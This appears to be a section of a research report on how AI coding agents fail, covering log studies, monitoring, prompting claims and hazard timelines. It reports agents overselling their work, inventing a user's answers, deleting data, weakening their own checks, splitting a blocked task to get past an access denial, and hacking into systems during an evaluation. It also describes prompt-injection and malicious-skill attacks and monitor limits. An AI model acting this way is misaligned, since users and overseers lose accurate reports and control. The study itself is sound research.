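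Developers may also have prevented some of the damage. Of the 1,504 episodes where the log showed a resolution, 91.49% required the developer to push back. Tang and colleagues conclude that the low rate of damage depends on people watching, and may not last as agents work alone for longer. Their concern is reasonable, but their method partly explains the high percentage. They counted a failure only if a developer objected, so a mistake that an agent fixed before anyone objected would not appear in the data.

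### One case in 1,870 sessions

If the 11 cases occurred in different sessions, the rate was about 1 in 1,870 sessions. Because there are so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 1 in 3,750 to 1 in 1,050. The interval accounts only for chance, not for labeling errors or an unusual sample.

At this rate, a developer would have a 0.05% chance of lasting damage in one session, but a million sessions would produce about 535 cases. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which would contain about 214 cases at the same rate. If only one in 20 of the people affected posted about it, that sample alone would produce about ten public reports. So true stories can appear steadily even when the risk in any one session is low.

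Even a low risk per session adds up for a heavy user. Someone who runs five sessions every working day completes about 1,250 in a year and would have roughly an even chance of at least one hard-to-reverse case, though it might be a premature release rather than a lost database. The risk also varies between projects. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. An average rate may therefore overstate the risk for most developers and greatly understate it for a few.

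### Why other logs give different rates

The dataset behind *SWE-chat* has grown since Tang and colleagues used it, and by September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Baumann and colleagues report that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and in another 45.7% pushed back after it had finished, about half of all turns in total.

For terminal agents, Tang and colleagues found about one episode for every 20 messages, in data that includes an earlier part of the same collection. The rates differ tenfold largely because the teams counted different things. Baumann and colleagues labelled every correction, rejection or failure report, while Tang and colleagues grouped related objections into one episode and kept only those with good evidence that the agent had gone wrong. A correction can also be an ordinary part of the work, such as when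 someone sees a first version and asks for something different. A language model scored 87.5% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* at least 50 out of 100 for success, so it is unlikely that half the turns contained a serious failure.

Baumann and colleagues also used a program to scan code for risky patterns before and after each commit. The scan can find problems that a developer never noticed, which would be missing from both public posts and a count of objections. Where the agent had written practically all the code, commits introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. People who let an agent write everything may differ in other ways, so the agent may not be responsible for the whole gap.

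Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also identified failures without relying on user objections. Transluce, a research organisation, used a language model to check for overselling by comparing what agents told their users with what the transcripts showed. An agent oversells when it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. A case was severe if the false claim was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use.

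In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a project and record the decisions for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all 16 questions, so the agent invented the user's choices and saved them as settled decisions. It withdrew the document after the user asked where the answers had come from. Nothing was lost, but false decisions in a file that other agents rely on could do a lot of harm later.

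No single base rate will describe agents in general. Using the same judge, Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from *SWE-chat*, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions by its own staff. The two groups' tasks, models and instructions may all have differed. Individual users can also affect the rate a great deal. When Transluce looked for agents that weakened checks on their own work, almost half of the severe cases came from one person's sessions.

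Benchmark rates are even harder to apply to ordinary use. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source agent called smolagents running on GPT-5. The agent deleted files without being asked in 24% of file-management tasks, but in none of the code-writing tasks. Some of the file-management tasks asked it to remove a particular file, which gave it more opportunities to remove the wrong one. The test also counted every unrequested deletion, including those a developer could undo in seconds. The 24% rate therefore does not contradict the 0.07% share of hard-to-reverse episodes in the logs.

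### What OpenAI's employees did not report

OpenAI has far more data on its own coding agents. IT Brief's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 reads each conversation after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and commands, and passes suspicious ones to people. The system covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

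Even if there were only ten million trajectories, 1,000 alerts would be one for every 10,000 trajectories. That is much lower than the rates from public logs, but the figures measure different things. The number of alerts depends on where OpenAI set the threshold, and one developer's session may include several trajectories. OpenAI's staff also work with their own company's tools and rules.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported internally, and it found others that might have gone unnoticed. Employee reports therefore missed some misbehaviour, even in a company full of people who understand agents and have a way to report problems. IT Brief doesn't say how many interactions employees reported or how many more the monitor found, so readers can't tell from its account what share employees missed.

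Catching everything that employees reported is also an easy test for a monitor. If they had reported a hypothetical 20 incidents, a monitor that missed one in seven would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. Subtle misbehaviour could escape both the employees and the monitor. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses.

One of the flagged cases would probably never have become a story. An agent received an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways round it, including splitting a suspicious task into small steps that each looked harmless, before it found an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the wording of its own instructions, and changing them made such incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them. Without this mundane explanation, a screenshot could easily have made the behaviour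 look like a plot.

### Comparing the reports with the logs

The relative reporting rate of deletions can now have a rough estimate. Suppose that D destructive operations and O other failures happen in use, and that people report them with probabilities r and s. Public reports then contain about D × r destructive operations and O × s other failures. The odds of a destructive operation among the reports are (D ÷ O) × (r ÷ s), which gives:

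odds among reports = odds in use × relative reporting rate

Al Hasan and Biswas labelled 134 of their 547 confirmed issues as destructive operations, so the odds among reports are 134 to 413, or 0.324. If we treat the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in the logs as destructive operations, the odds in use are 11 to 16,107, or 0.00068. The ratio of these odds, the relative reporting rate, is about 475. Chance alone could put it between about 255 and 885.

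Comparing the 134 issues with all 16,586 that Al Hasan and Biswas collected gives a very different result. The odds among reports fall to 134 to 16,452, and the relative reporting rate falls to about 12. Both calculations use the same number of deletions but compare them with different sets of other things people could have reported.

The total of 547 confirmed issues is too low because it excludes bugs without wider operational harm, and the logs contain many similar small failures. The 16,586 issues include setup problems and feature requests, which are not agent failures, so that total is too high. The best total would be the number of issues that describe something a developer would have objected to in a chat, but nobody has counted those. If there were 3,000, for example, the relative reporting rate would be about 68.

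The choice of log episodes matters just as much.

| Destructive operations among reports | Equivalent episodes in the logs | Relative reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 134 of 547 confirmed issues | 11 of 16,118 episodes | 475 |
| 134 of 547 confirmed issues | 11 of the 1,372 episodes that damaged a system | 40 |
| 134 of 547 confirmed issues | 322 of 16,118, if 2% were hard to reverse | 16 |
| 134 of all 16,586 issues | 11 of 16,118 episodes | 12 |
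| 134 of 547 confirmed issues | All 1,372 episodes that damaged a system | 3.5 |

The second row is arguably the fairest comparison because both figures cover failures with real consequences, but the categories still differ. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unauthorised deletions of data, code or system files. Tang and colleagues counted damage that was hard to reverse, which includes an unapproved release but excludes a deletion the developer could easily undo. The last row counts every damaging episode as a destructive operation, which is far too broad because most of them involved broken code.

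The public reports and the logs also come from different groups of users. Most of the public reports came from users of Claude Code, which accounts for only about a third of the logged sessions. The logs may also miss some of the worst deletions. SpecStory keeps its files inside the project, so an agent that wipes the project folder could delete the log too. And a developer who has just lost customer data may decide not to publish that day's log.

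An objection in a chat is also a kind of report, though it is much easier to make than a public issue. Developers presumably object more reliably to a lost database than to a small coding error they can fix themselves. If so, the logs already over-represent deletions relative to small errors, and the true relative reporting rate is higher than the one calculated here.

People probably do over-report destructive operations relative to other failures, as the research on rumour and risk predicted, but the evidence is not conclusive. Using all 16,586 issues with the 2% figure would give a rate of 0.4, meaning that people under-report them. That combination is unlikely because it counts every feature request as a failure and assumes the highest number of serious cases that the second model's result allows. Still, the plausible range of over-reporting runs from a few times to several hundred times.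 A firmer estimate would require the same people to sort reports and logs from the same product into the same categories.

### More use or worse behaviour

Incidents posted on X rose from 65 in the first month of the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues to 319 in the last. Growth in agent use could explain the whole 4.9-fold rise only if use had doubled roughly every seven and a half weeks during the 17 or so weeks between the middles of those two months.

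Use grew faster than that for at least part of the period. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that weekly Claude Code users had doubled in the six weeks since 1 January. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported the same figure, which came from the company. IT Brief (2026) reported an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Claude Code wrote 4% of public commits on GitHub, twice its share a month earlier. If use had kept doubling every six weeks, it would have grown about sevenfold over the 17 weeks, more than enough to explain the rise.

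Nobody has published figures showing whether this pace began in October or continued into March. If the number of users only doubled over the whole period, that would leave a 2.5-fold rise unexplained. Changes in how people used agents could explain part of it. In the sessions that Anthropic analysed, the share devoted to operating software, such as deploying it or running live systems, rose from 14% in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026. An agent can do more visible damage in that work than when drafting a function. If most of the incidents came from such work, twice as many users and a share 1.5 times as large would produce a threefold rise. A moderate increase in people's willingness to post, or in the quality of their screenshots, could account for the rest.

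These figures cover one company's coding agent, whereas the study of X also included chatbots and other companies' products. They show only that growth in use could explain the rise. The fall in episodes per message in the logs is consistent with that explanation, since it gives no sign that agents were getting worse overall. But an agent could make fewer ordinary mistakes and still cause more of the strange incidents that people post on X. Tang and colleagues did not sort their episodes by the criteria used in the study of X, so the logs cannot rule this out.

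### Failures too rare for ordinary logs

When a sample contains no cases of an event, a rough 95% upper limit on the event's rate is three divided by the sample size. A type of disaster that never occurred in 20,574 sessions could still happen as often as once in about 6,900 sessions. At that rate, 100 million sessions would produce about 14,600 disasters.

A larger sample lowers the limit, but only for sessions like those already in it. If OpenAI's monitor had covered ten million trajectories, missed nothing and found no case at the highest level, the limit would be about one in 3.3 million. In July 2026, a few months after OpenAI published its figures, agents it was evaluating for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An estimate based on everyday coding has little bearing on such an evaluation, because the task, tools and incentives are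 all different.

Anthropic made a similar distinction when it assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. It argued that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The argument is plausible, though the company has an interest in reassuring its customers. If the argument is right, researchers would learn very little about such incidents from millions more everyday sessions. They would have to study the unusual conditions directly, in tests where an agent can attempt serious harm but cannot reach real systems.

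## Popular claims put to the test

Besides stories about failures, practitioners share claims about what makes an agent work better or worse. Settling these claims usually requires changing one thing in an experiment and comparing the results, because too much differs between sessions to tell from logs. Researchers have tested several popular claims this way, and companies have investigated others, though some of the tests used chatbots or exam questions instead of agents at work.

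### Threats and tips

The belief that offering a language model a tip improves its answers comes partly from a joke. In late 2023 a user on X joked about tipping ChatGPT, then tried it and reported that promising $200 produced longer answers, though longer answers are not necessarily better. The programmer who blogs as minimaxir (2024) had accidentally found a related trick in March 2023, when adding "or you will DIE" to a chatbot's instructions helped make it obey a long list of rules. When the same blog later demonstrated a tip, one commenter on Hacker News objected that nobody could quantify the effect. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin nevertheless gave the idea some authority by saying that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

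In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how tips and threats affect models' answers. They gave five models 198 PhD-level science and 100 engineering multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a neutral prompt or one of eight additions, such as a $1,000 tip, a threat to kick a puppy, or an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed. They repeated every combination 25 times because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

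Threats and tips made no meaningful difference overall. Of the 80 comparisons with the neutral prompt, 15 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about four at the usual threshold. The additions therefore sometimes affected the answers, but 14 of the 15 cases involved two Gemini models, and the effects went in both directions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that a question was important to the user's career lowered its science score by four percentage points. A story about a mother's cancer treatment raised the same model's engineering score by almost ten points. The shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' engineering scores because they replied to the email instead of answering the question.

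Scores on individual questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. Much of this could be chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 attempts has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the experiment allowed nearly 12,000 such comparisons. Someone who tries a threat once, after a wrong answer, gets a far noisier result, and is more likely to post about it if the next answer is right. The same group had already reported, in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), that small changes in wording can dramatically change the same model's results.

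The claim is false as a general rule for these models and questions. But the models are now old, and answering exam questions is unlike an agent's work. For example, a multiple-choice question has no steps to skip, so the experiment doesn't test Meiklejohn's theory that urgency makes an agent skip steps.

### Context files

Makers of coding agents recommend context files, and *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* found one in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories. The claim that these files make agents better could mean that agents finish more tasks, or that they work faster or more cheaply. Researchers have tested these claims separately.

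In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how a project's context file affects an agent's speed. They had Codex redo 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without each project's file. With the file, the median time fell from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds, and the model wrote less text. They did not test whether the code worked, but they checked the output of 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

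*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether the agents' code worked. Four agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written context files, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. The agents also attempted both sets with model-generated context files. Neither kind of file changed the success rate by more than chance could explain, and both raised costs.

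Khatri (2026) tried to reconcile these results in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* by running Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks each. Success rates varied by less than six percentage points between agents that had no file, agents that had the whole file and agents that could look up project notes when needed. But Khatri calculated that an experiment this size would miss even a 30-point difference 43% of the time.

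| Study and type of file | Tasks completed | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues, developers' files | Not tested | Median time down 28.64%; median output down 16.58% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | Up 2.4%, within chance | Cost up by as much as 19% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | Down 0.5% and 2% on the two sets, within chance | Cost up 20% and 23% |
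| Khatri, developers' files | No detectable change | Mostly unchanged |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because a file can save time without helping an agent finish more tasks. Khatri found a possible example in a project whose file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and took about 23% less time. Khatri noticed this in five tasks and only after the experiment, so it needs a separate test.

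The studies do conflict on efficiency, though. Both teams ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2, but Lulla and colleagues found that context files brought a saving, while Gloaguen and colleagues found an extra cost. Lulla and colleagues used changes of at most 100 lines, and only projects whose context files covered conventions, structure and purpose. Gloaguen and colleagues used more varied tasks, the largest of which changed almost 2,000 lines. Lulla and colleagues suspected that the files spared the agent from exploring the project, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that they did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps agents took to reach a relevant file. Agents with context files also ran more tests and read more of the project, which would raise costs. It is also possible that Codex was faster in Lulla's study because it did less of the job, since nobody has checked whether the code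 it wrote works.

Context files do change what agents do. In Gloaguen's experiment, agents used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it and almost never if it did not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats following instructions and completing tasks as different effects, and an agent that follows outdated instructions can do worse. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the context file contradicted the existing code. For example, a file might require one way of recording messages when every module used another. Claude Code and Codex, running on models from autumn 2026, followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

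Xu and Wu's remedy was to add one sentence to the user's own context file, telling the agent to follow the code when code and documentation disagree. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Real files rarely contradict the code throughout, so the effect would be smaller in ordinary projects.

Advice about how to write the files has less support. Many guides recommend keeping them short, and some say where to put the important rules. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether Claude Code would add a required comment to each function it wrote. Across 1,650 sessions, neither the file's length, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position had a detectable effect. Both might matter more for a rule that takes judgement to apply. Choosing the right rules may not matter much either. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study in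 which randomly chosen rules worked about as well as ones people had selected, and only outright prohibitions helped on their own.

A context file makes an agent more likely to follow a project's conventions, but no study reviewed here shows that it makes the agent more likely to complete its task.

### Context rot

A model's context is all the text it can draw on at one time, including instructions, earlier messages, files and command output. In June 2025, Willison (2025) reposted a Hacker News comment suggesting the name "context rot" for a decline in output quality as the context grows, especially when it fills with "distractions and dead ends". The commenter, Workaccount2, noticed the decline from around 100,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5 and dealt with it by summarising the work and starting a new session.

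Later that month Willison applied the name more broadly, to four problems that the writer Drew Breunig had described, including errors that the model keeps referring back to and new information that conflicts with old. Such problems don't require a long context. In July the company Chroma published measurements under the same name, and Hamel's *P6*, a page of notes on a talk about the measurements, credited Chroma with coining the term.

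Chroma makes a database that finds relevant passages so that developers can give a model only those. It therefore benefits if people distrust long contexts, and *Context Rot* was written by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, two of whom co-founded the company. However, Chroma released its code so that others could repeat the tests. When kellyhongsn announced the results on Hacker News, a reader replied that they had "definitely noticed this anecdotally".

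Long tasks are usually harder as well as longer, which makes the claim difficult to test. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) therefore kept the question the same and added irrelevant text. In one test, 18 models had to find a sentence about a classmate's writing advice among unrelated essays. They did worse as the text grew, and the decline was steeper when the question's wording was less similar to the answer's. Adding a similar but wrong sentence, such as one about a professor's writing advice, also lowered their scores. In another test, models answered 306 questions about old chats, given either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300). Every model did better with the short version. Part of the gap for Claude models came from declining to answer, which is less dangerous than giving a confident wrong answer.

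Chroma found that performance declined as input grew longer, but the decline varied by model and task and had no common starting point. *Don't trust large context windows* (Garrit, 2026) describes a "dumb zone" that starts at around 100,000 tokens, however much text a model can accept. The post credits this cutoff to a video, but cites research by Chroma and others as evidence that performance declines gradually. Workaccount2 gave the same figure in 2025 for a single model.

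Newer models still show the decline, but its size varies widely. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, scores over the full range were 24.3% lower than scores up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7. But GLM-4.7 accepts only about 200,000 tokens, and the testing software cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's limit, so much of its loss probably came from missing text rather than rot. The decline also depended on the type of task. GPT-5.2's score for finding information fell from 88.21 to 47.31, but it remained almost perfect at learning from examples. For many models, scores for understanding code fell less than scores for finding information.

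These tests gave models a long text all at once, whereas an agent accumulates its own failed attempts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four openly available models as they searched for answers to difficult questions. The models often gave up, or gave wrong answers that they had marked as uncertain, long before their context windows were full. Among searches of similar length, this generally happened more often when more of the steps had been fruitless. Prompting the models to continue barely helped. On one benchmark, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's searches ended this way without such a prompt and 57.8% with it.

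Replacing the history with a summary whenever it grew too long worked much better, raising GLM-4.7's accuracy on that benchmark from 33.8% to 49.0%. The model also used its tools more than twice as often, so extra searching may account for much of the gain. Still, these results support what Workaccount2 said about the decline, the role of dead ends and the remedy, though the fixed limit of 100,000 tokens lacks support.

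### "The model has got worse"

Users who complain that a model has become worse usually can't see whether the company has changed anything, and a run of bad luck can feel like a decline. But Anthropic has twice investigated such complaints and found real faults.

The earlier complaints came in August and September 2025. On its status page, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that a bug had degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 responses for about a month, with more affected in the last week. The company later identified three separate faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and the third selected poor responses too often. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that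 the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same server, so one user could get poor responses repeatedly while another noticed nothing.

Some users had accused Anthropic of lowering quality on purpose. Willison quotes the company's denial that it ever does so because of demand, time of day or server load. But The Decoder reported that Anthropic also admitted it had taken too long to notice the faults.

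On 14 April 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported a new round of complaints. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", according to Gaugr, a company blog. This time, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the software around the model. Developers who used the model directly through its API were unaffected.

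LeadDev lists the changes. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to get faster replies. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning during a session, which Anthropic said made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. This last change can't have caused the backlash, which was already in the news on 14 April.

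Few individuals would have noticed the April change anyway. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. If a user's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, they would need to record about 2,900 tasks before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The forgetfulness caused by the March bug would have been much easier to notice.

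Users who said "the model has got worse" were therefore right that the product had got worse but wrong about which part had changed. The distinction matters because someone who knew that the default reasoning level had been lowered could have raised it again. Users who suspected a deliberate cut were also partly right. Anthropic maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it did choose to reduce reasoning to gain speed, and later called that a mistake. Anthropic conducted both investigations itself, and it has a reason to describe lapses as accidents.

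The theory that ChatGPT does less work in December fared worse. In late 2023 users complained that it had become lazy and left them to finish its code. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users then suggested that the model, which receives the current date with its instructions, had learned from human writing that people slow down in December. To test this, the developer Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with a date in December. Replies averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December.

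The researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the test with 80 replies per date and found no significant difference. His result does not refute Lynch's, because a test of that size had only slightly more than an even chance of detecting the difference Lynch reported. But even Lynch's result gives the theory little support, since replies that are 5% shorter hardly explain unfinished code. There is better evidence for the complaint itself, because in January 2024 OpenAI released a version of the model intended to reduce "laziness".

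### Apologies as explanations

After an agent fails, its user often asks it why. The agent may give a motive that no log of commands can confirm, as when Replit's agent said it had panicked.

Researchers have tested such explanations by secretly influencing a model's answer and then reading the reasons it gives. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on a new question, even when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting these biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern. The others gave plausible arguments about the question.

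Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

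In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum roughly while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it gave the textbook explanation of carrying the one. People often blame mistakes on panic or haste, so a model trained on human writing could similarly produce "I panicked" regardless of what had happened inside it.

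But models do have some access to their own workings. In a later Anthropic experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified the concept in about 20% of trials. METR found that written reasoning was much more informative when a model needed several steps to use a hint, because it then had to work through those steps in writing. An investigator may therefore learn more from the reasoning a model recorded before a deletion than from the apology it wrote afterwards.

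Agents also differ in what they disclose. In Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated context files, Claude Code and Codex both usually followed the file, but Claude Code pointed out the conflict between file and code in 79 of 80 final replies, while Codex did so in two of 80. The replies don't prove why either agent followed the file.

None of these experiments involved an apology for a deleted database. An investigator could give the log of such a failure to a different model, tell that model it had written the commands, and ask why. If the second model produced the same confession, the original would be no evidence that the agent had special insight into the cause. Until someone runs that test, an agent's explanation is best treated as a guess to be checked, for example by removing the supposed cause and running the task again.

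### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge their own work. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted a large time saving.

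The 2025 trial is out of date as evidence that AI slows programmers down today, because its developers mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considered these estimates unreliable, partly because many developers had avoided submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Leaving out those tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. The original trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge the effect of a tool they have just used.

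### Noticing a problem and explaining it

Users seem better at noticing some faults than at explaining them. They noticed the faults in Claude before Anthropic had identified them, but often blamed the model or a deliberate cut in quality. They were also right that ChatGPT was leaving code unfinished, but not that December was the reason. Users can notice a fault just by comparing today's output with last week's, but explaining it may require access to servers and internal settings that only the company has.

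But users misjudge some things. People who believed tips worked saw an improvement that the experiment did not find, and METR's developers felt faster when they were slower. Both groups were judging an average over many varied tasks, which is much harder to notice than an agent forgetting what it was doing. Workaccount2's comment also shows that a user's explanation can be largely right, at least when the cause is visible in the session.

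The complaints that proved right may also make users seem better at noticing faults than they are. A company is more likely to publish an investigation that found a fault than one that found nothing. Some users are also probably always complaining that a model has got worse, so some complaints will coincide with real faults by luck. An AI company could measure how well its users notice faults by comparing daily complaint counts with its own record of changes, including harmful changes that nobody complained about.

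## Whether stories change practice faster than formal guidance

A company can change its product within days of an angry post, while a standards body has to draft, consult on and publish its advice. The dates for three well-known hazards partly support the expectation that stories change practice faster than formal guidance, but in two of the three cases relevant guidance already existed when the story broke, and the products' makers had not applied it.

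The guidance comes mainly from OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of common security flaws many programmers use; NIST, the US standards agency; and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and digital services in Singapore.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, somebody puts instructions into text that a model has to process, and the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions. The data researcher Riley Goodside posted examples on 11 September 2022. He told GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an order to ignore the translation and write "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 wrote that instead. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gave the attack its name the next day.

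Three days later, Twitter users tried the attack on a bot that promoted remote work for the site Remoteli.io. Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot shut down the same day, according to CCStartup's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022). The shutdown stopped the attacks but did not fix the vulnerability. Within the week, Willison had published a post called "I don't know how to solve prompt injection".

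Product design took longer to change. On 1 March 2023, 170 days after Willison named prompt injection, OpenAI introduced a message format that labels which text comes from the developer and which from the user, hoping this would help models resist injections. In August 2023, 323 days after Willison's post, OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its first list of risks for applications built on language models. The references for that entry include academic papers and posts from Embrace the Red, a security researcher's blog, so practitioners' demonstrations did reach the people who wrote the guidance. NIST described the attack in a January 2024 report.

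Neither the products nor the guidance solved prompt injection. In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, and the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, still described the problem as unsolved. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI had given too little detail about its defences at the launch.

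### Agents with access to production data

On 18 July 2025, Jason Lemkin posted about his deleted database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that staff had worked over the weekend and begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). NDTV reported that he also promised a postmortem and a planning mode in which users could discuss a project with the agent without risking their code. The separation was soon in beta testing, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that it would apply to all new apps.

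OWASP had covered the hazard 717 days before Lemkin's post. Its August 2023 list included "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP advised developers to restrict permissions and have a person approve high-impact actions. The idea that a program should have only the access its job requires dates at least to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder.

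The story appears in later guidance. In December 2025, OWASP published a list of risks specific to agents, which names Replit in an example of an agent running commands that destroy production data. IMDA published its own framework for agents on 22 January 2026, 188 days after Lemkin's post.

The story did not make Replit less keen on autonomy. On 19 September 2025, nine weeks after the incident, Replit (2025) gave users a choice of autonomy levels, the highest of which offered "completely autonomous planning". This is consistent with the earlier change, because an agent that cannot reach live data can do more on its own without putting that data at risk.

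### Malicious add-ons for personal agents

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its user's computer, where it can read email, run commands and control other programs. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts, and many download these from a public directory called ClawHub. In late January 2026, as OpenClaw was becoming popular, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a skill with a harmless hidden payload, inflated its download count until it ranked first, and described on X how developers had run it. On 1 February the security company Koi reported 341 malicious skills in the directory. Many looked like useful tools but included instructions for users to install an extra program, which stole their passwords.

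On 7 February, less than two weeks after O'Reilly's demonstration, OpenClaw announced that it would scan skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. A scanner can recognise known malware but may miss a skill that tells the agent in plain English to send private files to a stranger.

Here too, some guidance came first. OWASP's December 2025 list has an entry on the agentic supply chain, the outside tools and components that an agent relies on. One of its examples is a malicious add-on that imitated the email service Postmark and secretly copied users' messages to an outsider. Researchers had exposed that add-on in September 2025, so the guidance came about seven weeks before the OpenClaw story but more than two months after the Postmark one. NIST was still asking the public in January 2026 how to make agents secure. In March, about six weeks after O'Reilly's demonstration, China's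 national computer emergency team warned specifically about malicious OpenClaw skills.

### The lags compared

| Hazard and starting date | Early product response | Formal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, 12 September 2022 | Bot shut down after 3 days; OpenAI's new message format after 170 days | OWASP list after 323 days; NIST report after about 16 months |
| Access to production data, 18 July 2025 | Separate databases announced after 2 days | OWASP on excessive agency 717 days earlier; OWASP list naming Replit after about 5 months; IMDA framework after 188 days |
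| Malicious OpenClaw skills, late January 2026 | Malware scanning announced in under 2 weeks | OWASP on agent supply chains about 7 weeks earlier; Chinese warning after about 6 weeks |

In all three cases, somebody changed or withdrew a product before any new guidance appeared. How quickly they did so depended heavily on whether anyone knew how to fix the problem. Separating two databases is ordinary engineering, and Replit controlled both. No company had a comparable fix for prompt injection, because a model reads its instructions and the attacker's text as one stream.

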